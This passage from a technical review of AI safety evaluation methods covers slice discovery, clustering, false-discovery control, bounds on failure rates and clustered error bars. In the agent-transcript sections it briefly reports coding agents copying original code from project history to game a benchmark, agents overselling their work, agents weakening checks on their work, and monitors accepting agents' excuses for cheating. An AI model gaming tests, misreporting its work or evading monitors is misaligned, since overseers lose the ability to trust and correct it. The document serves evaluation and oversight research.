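To score a group's name, Balakrishnan and colleagues take two random prompts from the group and have GPT-5.4 mini estimate what share of the name's content each prompt supports. They record the lower share, so a name that fits only one prompt gets a low score. On 256 real user prompts, the average was 22.6% for EvalTree and 41.7% for COMPREHEND. COMPREHEND's names are longer, at about 22 words against 6, but length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because EvalTree's score fell to 17.6% when it was asked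 for longer names.

Paid raters also scored 30 of COMPREHEND's descriptions. They found 66.4% of a description's content supported by prompts in the group, and 58.9% supported by a similar prompt just outside it. Applying these descriptions to new prompts would therefore include many that the method would leave out. The evaluator should report the failure rate for all test prompts that fit the description, not only those in the original group.

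### Sparse features

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, look for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. The input is a large collection of text, along with the probability that each of the two models gives to every word. A third model supplies an embedding of each word in its context, with 768 numbers. Adding the two probabilities gives a list x of 770 numbers for each word. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these lists from a few components:

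f(x) = TopK(max(0, W₁x + b₁)),  x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂

The list f(x) has 3,000 entries, called features, and TopK sets all but about 50 to zero for an average word. Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to bring the rebuilt list x̂ close to x. Because so few features are active at once, each one tends to stand for something specific, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were". Tjuatja and Neubig enlarge the two probabilities until they make up 70% of the list's total magnitude, much as Domino gives extra weight to labels and predictions.

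For each feature, Tjuatja and Neubig collect up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly. They keep the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. They then use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the words belong together, name the group, and check the name in a second round. The output is a list of named features for which one model assigns higher probabilities than the other. Tjuatja and Neubig still had to rewrite some names by hand and discard groups that made no sense.

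Chat training raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.9 to 13.9. Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two models, including features of narrative style and web markup. Both results can hold because each feature covers a small group of words, and the chat version can be worse on most of the rest. Perplexity alone would not have shown where the chat version was better.

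The method's main weakness for safety work is that it examines how models predict existing text, which differs from answering a request. Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether their features also appear in what models write, using a larger Llama model and OLMo, a model from another family. Six of eight predicted differences appeared in the models' writing, but they concerned features such as tabs and commas. The method also needs word probabilities, which some developers don't provide. An evaluator could replace these with a judge's harm scores for whole responses, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

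### Clustering on content and predictions

Clusters based only on content can mix a model's successes with its failures, while clusters based only on its predictions can group unrelated texts. Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, a paper from August, use both. The input is a set of labelled texts and a classifier. They represent each text by its embedding z followed by the classifier's predicted probabilities p, with both scaled to length one. The squared distance between two texts is then

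‖z₁ − z₂‖² + α² · ‖p₁ − p₂‖²

where α sets the weight of the predictions. Their method links each text to its 15 nearest neighbours and separates the resulting network into densely linked communities, which are the slices. A language model then writes new training examples for labels that are scarce in a slice, and the cycle repeats with the retrained classifier.

With the default α of 0.1, completely different predictions add at most 0.02 to the squared distance, the same as a difference of 0.01 in the cosine similarity of the embeddings. The predictions therefore mainly separate texts that are about equally similar in content. Rao and colleagues varied the weight α in two tasks, sorting tweets about disasters and marking names in text. The second column of results uses F1, a score that falls when the model misses names or marks the wrong ones.

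| Basis of the clusters | Disaster tweets: worst-group accuracy | Names in text: worst-group F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Content and predictions (α = 0.1) | 71.8% | 63.8% |
| Predictions only | 65.5% | 61.8% |

The full method's advantage over using content alone is modest, given that its repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on both tasks. The evidence against using predictions alone is stronger.

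Rao and colleagues also compared the slices with groups recorded in the data, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement ranged from 0.268 for the sources of security documents to 0.637 for the five disasters. The method divided the tweets about the five disasters into 10 to 12 slices, so it may have found real but unrecorded divisions within a disaster.

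The slices have no names, so a person or a language model has to describe them afterwards. Rao and colleagues tested the method only on tasks with fixed labels, and a free-form response has no short list of probabilities to use as p. A judge's scores for refusal, helpfulness and harm could be used instead, but the slices would then be endogenous and change with each new version of the model.

### Confirming a few members

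Sometimes an evaluator has noticed a few related failures and wants to find the rest. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts with a few examples a person has marked as inside or outside the slice. A small classifier learns from these and estimates the chance that each remaining example belongs. If the estimates for three examples are 97%, 52% and 4%, the person labels the second next, because its label would be the most informative. The method then retrains the classifier and repeats the process. The final classifier can find members of the slice in new data.

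Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B as input to the small classifier. Existing labels replaced the person's answers. For the slice "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels. At twenty seconds each, a person could supply 250 labels in under an hour and a half. Choosing uncertain examples also worked better than choosing examples at random.

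The number of labels needed depended heavily on the type of slice. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough to detect identity slices such as "female" and "Christian" accurately, but detection of "disagree" hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. Comments about Christians share words like "church", whereas people can disagree with a comment on any topic, in any tone. Slices in safety tests, such as "the user is trying to hide a purpose", may be more like "disagree" than like the identity slices.

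The 85.8% figure probably makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because it is the highest test accuracy that Zhang and colleagues saw, and the classifier needed careful tuning. Accuracy is also hard to interpret for an uncommon slice. If 20% of comments belong to the slice, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. An evaluator should also report how many true members the classifier finds and how many of its selections are correct. The method also requires someone to notice the slice first.

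### Clustering transcripts of agents

An agent that writes code or browses the web may take hundreds of actions in one session, so evaluators usually have to summarise transcripts before clustering them. In *TraceDance* (2026), a language model summarised each of 20,000 real agent sessions in two short phrases, one for the subject and one for the type of task. The researchers clustered each set of phrases into 20 groups, and a stronger model named the groups. *Search and clustering*, a guide by the research lab Transluce to its Docent tool, describes a more targeted process in which the user selects the failed runs, searches them using a written description of a suspected problem, and clusters the results to see which problems are most common.

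Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, leave the final judgment to a person. Their tool summarises each action, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights areas where one model has more actions than others. They used it on Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a project and has an agent rewrite it. In one area, the model MiniMax M2.5 had an unusual number of actions that inspected the project's history. The history still contained the original code, which the model was copying. MiniMax's score dropped significantly after this flaw in the benchmark was fixed.

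Comparing groups makes this method efficient but also limits it. *Hodoscope* (2026), the paper accompanying the tool, reports that the tool is less useful when misbehaviour is equally common in every group, and that a behaviour occurring in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5 to label 8,600 real coding sessions. After reading sessions, the researchers chose to measure overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. They wrote detailed instructions for the model to label each behaviour. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

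One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no monitoring or review to evade. The overall rate is therefore a poor predictor of evasion in a particular workplace, and a rate for sessions with review rules would be more useful. That slice would also be exogenous if the rules were in place before the agent began.

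### Generating tests within a suspected slice

If a test set contains only 12 prompts of a certain kind and the model fails on three, the failure rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 57%. A language model can write 200 more prompts that fit the description, and 200 counterparts that differ only in the property suspected of causing the failures. A clear difference in how often the model fails on the two sets would support both the description and the failure rate.

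*ProbeLLM* (2026) automates this kind of search and groups individual failures into broader types. It warns that ambiguous prompts and wrong reference answers can make the tested model appear to fail. If 15 of 200 generated prompts are faulty and the judge counts all of them as failures, even a perfect model appears to fail 7.5% of the time. Someone should therefore read a sample of the generated prompts before running them. The failure rate on generated prompts also doesn't predict the failure rate among users, who may send an easier or harder mix.

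### When the judge shares the blind spot

All of these methods can miss a slice if the judge doesn't recognise its failures. Suppose a test of 10,000 prompts includes 200 that use drug slang. The tested model doesn't recognise the slang and gives unsafe answers to 60 of them. The judge learned from similar data and misses nearly all of these:

| Prompts | Number | Unsafe responses | Marked unsafe by the judge | True failure rate | Measured failure rate |
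|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drug slang | 200 | 60 | 3 | 30% | 1.5% |
| All others | 9,800 | 98 | 88 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The slice's true lift is 29 percentage points, but its measured lift is only 0.6 points, too small for any search to find. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because the judge would mislabel those too.

There is some evidence that judges make such errors. Zhong and colleagues found that models monitoring agents often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuse for cheating, and suggest that similar training may be the reason. *FailureScope* (2026) reports gaps of 73 to 100 percentage points, in adversarial tests, between a judge's verdicts and the results of running the output. Simpler scoring methods also miss cases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a 2026 guide, describes an evaluation of hacking skills in which a keyword search missed some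 clear refusals.

A labelling model that assigns prompts to slices can hide a failure even when the judge is perfect. Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts use slang, and the labelling model labels 80% of them correctly but also labels 5% of the others as slang. The labelled slice then has 650 prompts, only 160 of which use slang, and its failure rate is about 8%, compared with 30% for actual slang prompts. The labelling model is right about nearly 95% of all prompts, but slang prompts are so rare that those it labels correctly are outnumbered by the other prompts it mislabels as slang.

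An evaluator can reduce these risks by using judges from several developers and reading the cases where they disagree. The log-analysis guide also suggests giving the labelling model an "other" category and asking it to explain each use, which can reveal properties missing from the list. Neither step helps if all the models misunderstand the same slang.

### Checking the labels against people

People should label a random sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include responses the judge marked safe, because reviewing only the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not misses. Transluce tried its instructions on 100 random sessions, checked the cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set labelled by hand. It also had a second model challenge every severe verdict. These checks protect well against false alarms, but with a severe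 rate near 2%, the 100 sessions would include only about two severe ones, too few to show how many the judge misses.

In the slang example, the judge marked 9,909 responses safe, but 67 of them were unsafe. A random sample of 300 would contain about two of the 67, and about 13% of the time it would contain none. Even after a sample with none, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, or roughly 100 unsafe responses. Overall agreement is no better a check, since the judge is correct on 99.3% of all responses despite these misses.

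Sampling separately within suspected slices is much more informative. Of the 197 slang responses that the judge marked safe, a random 100 would include about 29 unsafe ones. Applying that share to all 197 and adding the three that the judge caught gives

3 + 0.29 × 197 ≈ 60 unsafe responses

which recovers the true failure rate of 30%. Someone has to suspect the slang first, so it helps to ask people who know the hazard or the users which prompts a judge might misread. The reviewers must understand the slang too. The same procedure works for a labelling model, with samples from the prompts it placed inside the slice and those it left out.

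Human labels need checking too. When Balakrishnan and colleagues compared their judge with human raters, the average scores for how well a description fitted its members were almost identical (65.7% and 66.4%). On individual cases, however, the correlation was only 0.29 between the judge and a single rater, and 0.12 between two raters. At least two people should therefore label each example independently, and the evaluator should report how often they agree. If they often disagree about which prompts belong to a slice, its description needs rewriting before anyone calculates the slice's failure rate.

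## Testing whether a discovered slice is real

A slice with a clear description and reliable labels can still have a high failure rate by chance. Evaluators usually report a slice because it had the highest failure rate of many, and chance has often inflated that rate.

Take a test of 5,000 prompts divided into 50 separate slices of 100. The model's true failure rate is 5% in every slice, so there is nothing to find. A slice chosen in advance has a 2.8% chance of showing ten or more failures. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

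1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵⁰ ≈ 76%

An evaluator who checks all 50 slices has a three-in-four chance of finding one where the model seems to fail at least twice as often as it really does.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

If the evaluator repeated this test many times, the worst slice's failure rate would average about 10.5% in the test but 5% on 100 new prompts of the same kind. Each observed rate is the true rate plus some chance error, so the slice with the highest observed rate tends to have a large upward error. This happens even when each slice's own estimate is accurate, as *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) points out for medical data.

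Medical statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that it also affects confidence intervals. An interval calculated as if the subgroup had been chosen in advance misses the true value too often. In the example, a slice with 11 failures has an ordinary 95% interval of about 5.6% to 18.8%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. The worst slice has 11 or more failures, and therefore an interval that excludes the true rate, in about 44% of repetitions.

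The problem remains even when slices really differ. If one of the 50 slices had a true failure rate of 10%, it would have the highest observed rate, with no ties, only about 38% of the time. In those cases its observed rate would average about 13%, so even an evaluator who picked the right slice would, on average, overstate its failure rate.

Small slices are the most likely to show a high failure rate by chance. If the true failure rate is 5% in every slice, a slice of 20 prompts has a 26% chance of showing 10% or more, because that takes only two failures. A slice of 500 prompts would almost never show it. The risk of a false finding grows with the number of slices the search examined, including those the evaluator doesn't report. SliceLine, for instance, may score thousands of combinations to return a handful.

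### Using separate examples

The simplest remedy is to split the data into a discovery set, used to find slices, and a holdout set, used to measure their failure rates. Chance errors in the holdout set did not affect which slices were chosen, so they are as likely to lower a slice's measured failure rate as to raise it. The drawback is that each set has fewer prompts.

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) describe some difficulties with this remedy in their October review, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*. A clustering algorithm returns clusters even when the population has no groups, and there is no obvious rule for assigning examples from one half of the data to clusters found in the other. A rare group may also be missing from one half. A written description such as "asks for medical advice on behalf of a child" provides a rule for assigning examples, but a rare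 group may still be missing.

The winner's curse can return if an evaluator also uses the holdout set to select slices. For example, an evaluator who tests 20 slices on the holdout set and reports only the one with the highest failure rate there tends to overstate that slice's true rate. Rewording a slice's description after seeing the holdout results causes the same problem.

### The JANUS procedure

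JANUS, which Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, introduced in June, combines a holdout set with a way of estimating how many of the patterns found in the discovery set are due to chance. It tests yes-or-no properties of the examples, such as whether the input is long, in five steps:

1. Fix the list of properties, or the rule for defining them, before looking at any errors in the discovery set.
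2. Compute the lift of each property in the discovery set.
3. Make decoys by shuffling a property's yes-or-no values across the examples, and compute the lift of each decoy.
4. Choose a minimum size of lift, using the decoys to estimate what share of the selected properties would be false discoveries.
5. Recompute the lift of each selected property on the holdout set. Report the property only if the lift has the same sign, is at least 10 percentage points in size and is based on enough examples.

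A decoy has as many "yes" examples as the property it came from, but no connection with the errors, so its lift is due entirely to chance. For a minimum lift of τ, the estimated share of false discoveries is

(L / K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R(τ) is the number of real properties whose absolute lift is at least τ, and D(τ) is the same count for decoys. The ratio L/K adjusts for the different sizes of the two lists, and max(1, R(τ)) prevents division by zero.

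Suppose that five of 10 properties and eight of 200 decoys have a lift of at least 20 points. Since 4% of the decoys pass, we would expect about 0.4 of the 10 properties to pass by chance, which is 8% of the five that passed. JANUS sets the minimum lift at the smallest observed value for which this estimate is 10% or less, to keep as many properties as the limit allows.

The estimate can be too low. If no decoy reaches a given lift, the formula gives zero, even though chance could produce a lift that large.

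### Results with Claude Haiku 4.5

Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on a task with a difficulty they had built in. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a document made of linked tables. In the easy version, one table listed the code for each project. In the hard version, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. In one error, it gave the vendor's identifier instead of the code, as if it had stopped after one lookup.

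The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. The researchers used half the questions for discovery and half for the holdout set, and tested five properties and five combinations of them. JANUS confirmed six of the ten:

| Property of the question | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Lift in discovery set, in points | Lift in holdout set, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
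| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The three largest lifts shrank by 10 to 19 points on the holdout set, as expected from the winner's curse, while the three smallest grew.

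Five of the six findings are the same finding. The error rates imply that 80 questions had a long chain, and that 40 of those had tables written as running text. The model failed on 57.5% of the 40 with running text and 72.5% of the 40 without it, so running text went with fewer errors among long-chain questions. JANUS confirmed the combination only because every question in it had a long chain. A developer who read the fifth row as a formatting problem would try to fix the wrong thing. Before interpreting a confirmed combination, an evaluator should compare it with the broader slice that contains it.

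Repantis and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 200 different splits of the answers. JANUS confirmed the long chain in all 200, but the combination of three properties in only 132. The repeats show how much the result depends on the split, but they aren't independent evidence because they all use the same answers.

The other two tests used public benchmarks whose true error patterns are unknown. MuSiQue asks questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 asks multiple-choice questions about long documents. The model correctly answered 84 of 150 MuSiQue questions and 56 of the 115 LongBench questions that met the researchers' limits on length and format. JANUS confirmed none of the 7 properties tested on MuSiQue and none of the 41 tested on LongBench. For the same answers, SliceLine returned slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on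 LongBench.

An earlier analysis of the LongBench answers shows how such slices can arise. Of 34 properties, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one of these had a higher lift than 95% of the decoys. That property was containing many names of people, places or organisations, and the model's error rate was 36 points lower on texts that had it. On the holdout set, the difference was 5 points. The effect could still be real, but an evaluator who had reported 36 points would probably have been far from the true difference.

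### Comparison with Benjamini–Hochberg and max-T

Statisticians already had methods for this problem. These methods start with a p-value for each property, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For a yes-or-no property, a computer can calculate the p-value exactly by considering every way of assigning the same number of "yes" labels to the examples. At the usual 5% level, about two of 41 unrelated properties would pass by chance.

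The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false findings over many repeated audits. The evaluator sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a limit q, and finds the largest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q · r / L

The procedure then selects the r properties with the smallest p-values. With ten properties and q = 0.10, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.038 and the rest are above 0.2, the fourth is below its cut-off of 0.04, so the procedure selects all four properties, including the third, whose p-value of 0.035 is above its cut-off of 0.03.

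A max-T permutation test is stricter because it aims to limit the chance of even one false finding. It shuffles the errors across the examples, computes the lift of every property, and records the largest lift. After many shuffles, it selects only the properties whose real lift exceeds the recorded maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles. Each shuffle leaves the examples' properties unchanged, so the test accounts for which properties tend to occur together.

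On the 160 table questions, Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.10 selected the same six properties as JANUS. With q = 0.05 it selected two, and max-T selected three. All of these also passed the holdout check, and none of the methods selected anything on the public benchmarks. Accepting every p-value up to 0.05 selected only four of the ten properties. Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.10 selected more because its cut-off for the sixth-smallest of ten p-values is 0.06.

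Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the errors in each dataset 50,000 times, so that any pattern the methods reported was false. The table shows how often each method reported at least one:

| Data | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table questions | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
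| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The holdout check removed most false reports under either method, but JANUS produced more false reports on every dataset. Its decoys estimate how often chance produces a lift of a given size. For a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, the exact calculation already gives that frequency, so estimating it with 100 or 200 decoys only adds noise.

The LongBench figures show the effect of this noise. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a property that stands out alone passes only if no decoy matches its lift, because one match would bring the estimated share of false discoveries to 41%. If chance produces a lift that large 1% of the time, the property passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Benjamini–Hochberg would not accept it, since a single finding among 41 needs a p-value of 0.0024 or less.

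Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the chance of a false report on LongBench after the holdout check from 8.4% to 3.7%. That is still above the 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg, which needs no decoys. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better, and an evaluator with a fixed list of properties has little reason to prefer it.

Limiting false discoveries does not always reduce the number of true ones. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) compares ways of discovering behaviours on three tasks. A method called Self-Report averaged 8.1 discoveries, of which 3.6 passed verification, and its average false discovery rate was 67%. A method that controlled the chance of accepting a false finding averaged 6.1 discoveries, of which 5.9 passed, and its average false discovery rate was 1%. On the hardest task, however, the controlled method averaged only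 one discovery and had fewer verified discoveries than Self-Report.

### How large a difference an audit can detect

The public benchmarks may contain real patterns that JANUS missed. Its statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, was low at these sample sizes. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits in which one property truly raised the error rate from 40% to a higher figure, and counted how often JANUS confirmed it:

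| Set-up copied from | Difference of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table questions | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS therefore confirmed a real 10-point difference in fewer than 4% of simulations. In the LongBench set-up, it confirmed that difference 1.5% of the time, but reported a pattern 8.5% of the time when none existed. These two simulations differ in some details, but a single confirmed pattern from such a small audit would be weak evidence unless large differences were common.

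The 10-point minimum on the holdout set contributes to the low power. A true difference of exactly 10 points will appear as less than 10 about half the time, however large the sample. For a larger difference, Repantis and colleagues give an approximate number of holdout examples:

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π) ]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the error rates inside and outside the slice, δ is the true difference between them, c is the minimum difference the evaluator requires, π is the share of examples in the slice, and z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. If the minimum is 10 points, the slice contains half the examples, and the error rate outside it is 40%, a true difference of 15 points requires about 280 holdout examples. A true difference of 12 points requires about 1,700 because it is much closer to the minimum. These figures cover only the holdout step, and the slice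 must also pass the discovery step.

A minimum difference of 10 percentage points made sense when the model was wrong on 36% of the table questions. In a safety test where the model fails on 1% of prompts, the same minimum would usually exclude a slice with a failure rate of 8%. The evaluator should set the minimum at the smallest difference that would matter to users, then check whether the test has enough prompts to detect it.

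### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

To show that a model performs adequately in every slice, an evaluator needs an upper bound on each slice's failure rate, with all the bounds likely to be correct at once. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because the test could have had too little power to detect one.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct such bounds with the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new test sets. A computer draws n examples at random from the n test examples, allowing repeats, and recalculates the failure rate of every group. It does this hundreds of times and records the largest deviation from the original results across all groups, after adjusting for group size. Taking the 95th percentile of these largest deviations as t*, the lower bound for group G is

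ε̂(G) − t* · ŝ(G) / P(G)²

Here ε̂(G) is the observed difference between the group's rate and a target, P(G) is the group's share of the data, and ŝ(G) is a scaling factor. Upper bounds work the same way. The scaling makes the margin for most groups shrink with the square root of their size, so a group four times as large gets a margin half as wide. Groups below a chosen size, such as 1% of the data, get much wider margins.

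Because t* comes from the worst deviation over all the groups, the evaluator can pick the most alarming group after seeing the results and still rely on its bound. In one example with 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input variable, Cherian and Candès bounded how often a prediction method's intervals contained the correct value. The method was designed to achieve 90% overall. With 95% confidence, the rate was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

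The collection of groups can be infinite, as long as it is not too complex in a technical sense. Ranges of prompt length would qualify. Descriptions that a language model invents after reading the failures still need a holdout set, because they do not come from a collection fixed in advance.

The guarantee is approximate and gets closer to exact as the sample grows. In one simulation, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 examples and 90.5% of the time with 1,600. The method also certifies few groups when the sample is small. With the scaling, it certified 15% of the groups that met its standard when it had 100 examples, and 74% when it had 1,600.

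Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to report bad groups, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false assurance. The procedure is valid here even when groups overlap, as "Thai prompts" and "long prompts" do, if each outcome is pass or fail and the target is a known number. They applied it to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups where the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk was more than 5 percentage points above average. Earlier analyses had focused on race, but this one flagged nearly every group of people under 25.

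### Slices with no failures

Many slices in a safety test contain no failures at all, which does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no serious complications from keyhole operations. None of the published series they examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. They calculated that the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

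| Prompts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies to the mix of prompts tested in a slice. A test of 300 prompts with no failures, 30 in each of ten languages, supports a bound of 1% for that mix of languages but a weaker bound of 9.5% for any one language. To support 1% for each language, the evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts.

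Selecting the slices with the fewest failures is also misleading. If the true failure rate is 3% in each of 50 slices of 100 prompts, there is a 91% chance that at least one slice shows no failures. An evaluator who wants the upper bounds on all 50 failure rates to hold at the same time can split the 5% risk of error equally, allowing 0.1% for each slice. The bound for a slice with no failures in 100 prompts then rises from 3.0% to 6.7%.

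Whether a test with no failures is reassuring depends on what failure rate would be worrying. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on 1% of requests would have only a 0.5% chance of showing no failures, but a model that fails on 0.1% would have a 59% chance. Reducing that 59% to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. For a model that fails on 0.01% of requests, reaching the same 5% would require about 30,000.

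Comparing two models takes more data than bounding one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. With AdvBench, the chance of detecting this is 23%.

For rare failures, a more searching test may take less effort than a larger one. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the question is whether a model fails on 0.1% of prompts or half that, one unsuccessful campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure. The success rates are invented, and measuring them would require reference models already known to be safe or unsafe. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of model, an unsuccessful campaign would not help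 distinguish them.

### Repeated samples and related prompts

All these calculations assume independent trials. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts are not independent, so they provide less information than single responses to 300 different prompts. If the model has learned to refuse those 30 requests, it will probably refuse them every time, and the repeated samples won't show whether it would refuse other requests.

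Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

( Var(x) + E[σ²] / K ) / n

where x is the probability that the model fails on a given prompt, Var(x) measures how much this probability varies from prompt to prompt, and E[σ²] is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. More responses reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, prompts range evenly from those the model never fails to those it always fails. Two responses per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of prompts halves it.

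Related prompts cause the same problem. The MGSM benchmark contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the repeated problems gave 1.62. DROP asks many questions about each of 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

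Evaluators can estimate this loss with the design effect:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of responses, m is the number in each cluster, such as those to one prompt, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. For ten responses to each of 30 prompts, the effective size is 300 if ρ is 0, about 158 if ρ is 0.1, 55 if ρ is 0.5, and 30 if ρ is 1. The corresponding upper bounds after a clean test are roughly 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Kaur warns that putting an effective size into the 3/n rule is only a rough guide. A clean test also contains no information about ρ, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count only the 30 prompts.

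Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each, and reported that in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counted by prompt, the failure rate is 4 out of 328, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and we can't calculate from the report what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A report should state the number of prompts, the number of responses to each, and which of the two its failure rate counts.

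The usual corrections also need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the minimum, because standard errors tend to be too small with fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the normal distribution, including Miller's clustered ones, fail in small evaluations. The clearest case is a slice with no failures, where the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%.

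Repeated sampling is still useful for finding failures that occur occasionally on a given prompt, as in the Qwen experiment described at the beginning. It improves the estimate for the tested prompts, but drawing conclusions about the rest of the slice requires more prompts.

Clusters can also make a holdout check misleading. Suppose a contractor wrote 20 versions of one request about a forged prescription, and the model fails on all of them. A random split will put about ten versions in each half, so the holdout set will seem to confirm a slice about prescriptions. The evaluator should instead keep all versions of a request, and all responses to them, in the same half. Shuffling and the bootstrap should likewise move or draw whole clusters. An expert's adaptive attack counts as one cluster, and therefore one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt is based on the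 response to the last.

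## How the choice of slices can hide failures

Statistical checks apply only to the slices an evaluator has decided to examine. A report can therefore hide a group of prompts on which the model often fails, even when every failure rate and interval in it is correct. This can happen when the evaluator merges a slice that has a high failure rate with a larger one that has a low rate, leaves the slice out, divides the data along properties that don't separate the failures, or treats a lack of examples as evidence that there is no problem.

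### Merging a slice or leaving it out

Take a model that fails on 15 of 100 prompts about eating disorders and 9 of 900 prompts about general health. Those rates are 15% and 1%, but a report with a single health category would show 24 failures in 1,000 prompts, or 2.4%. In general,

merged rate = w · r_bad + (1 − w) · r_good

where r_bad and r_good are the two failure rates and w is the bad slice's share of the merged prompts. If a developer has promised to keep every category below 3%, it can keep that promise here without changing the model. It only has to merge the eating-disorder prompts with a group that fails 1% of the time and is more than six times as large.

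Merging slices can be a reasonable way to get more precise rates, but readers can recover the separate rates only if the report also gives the counts for each original slice.

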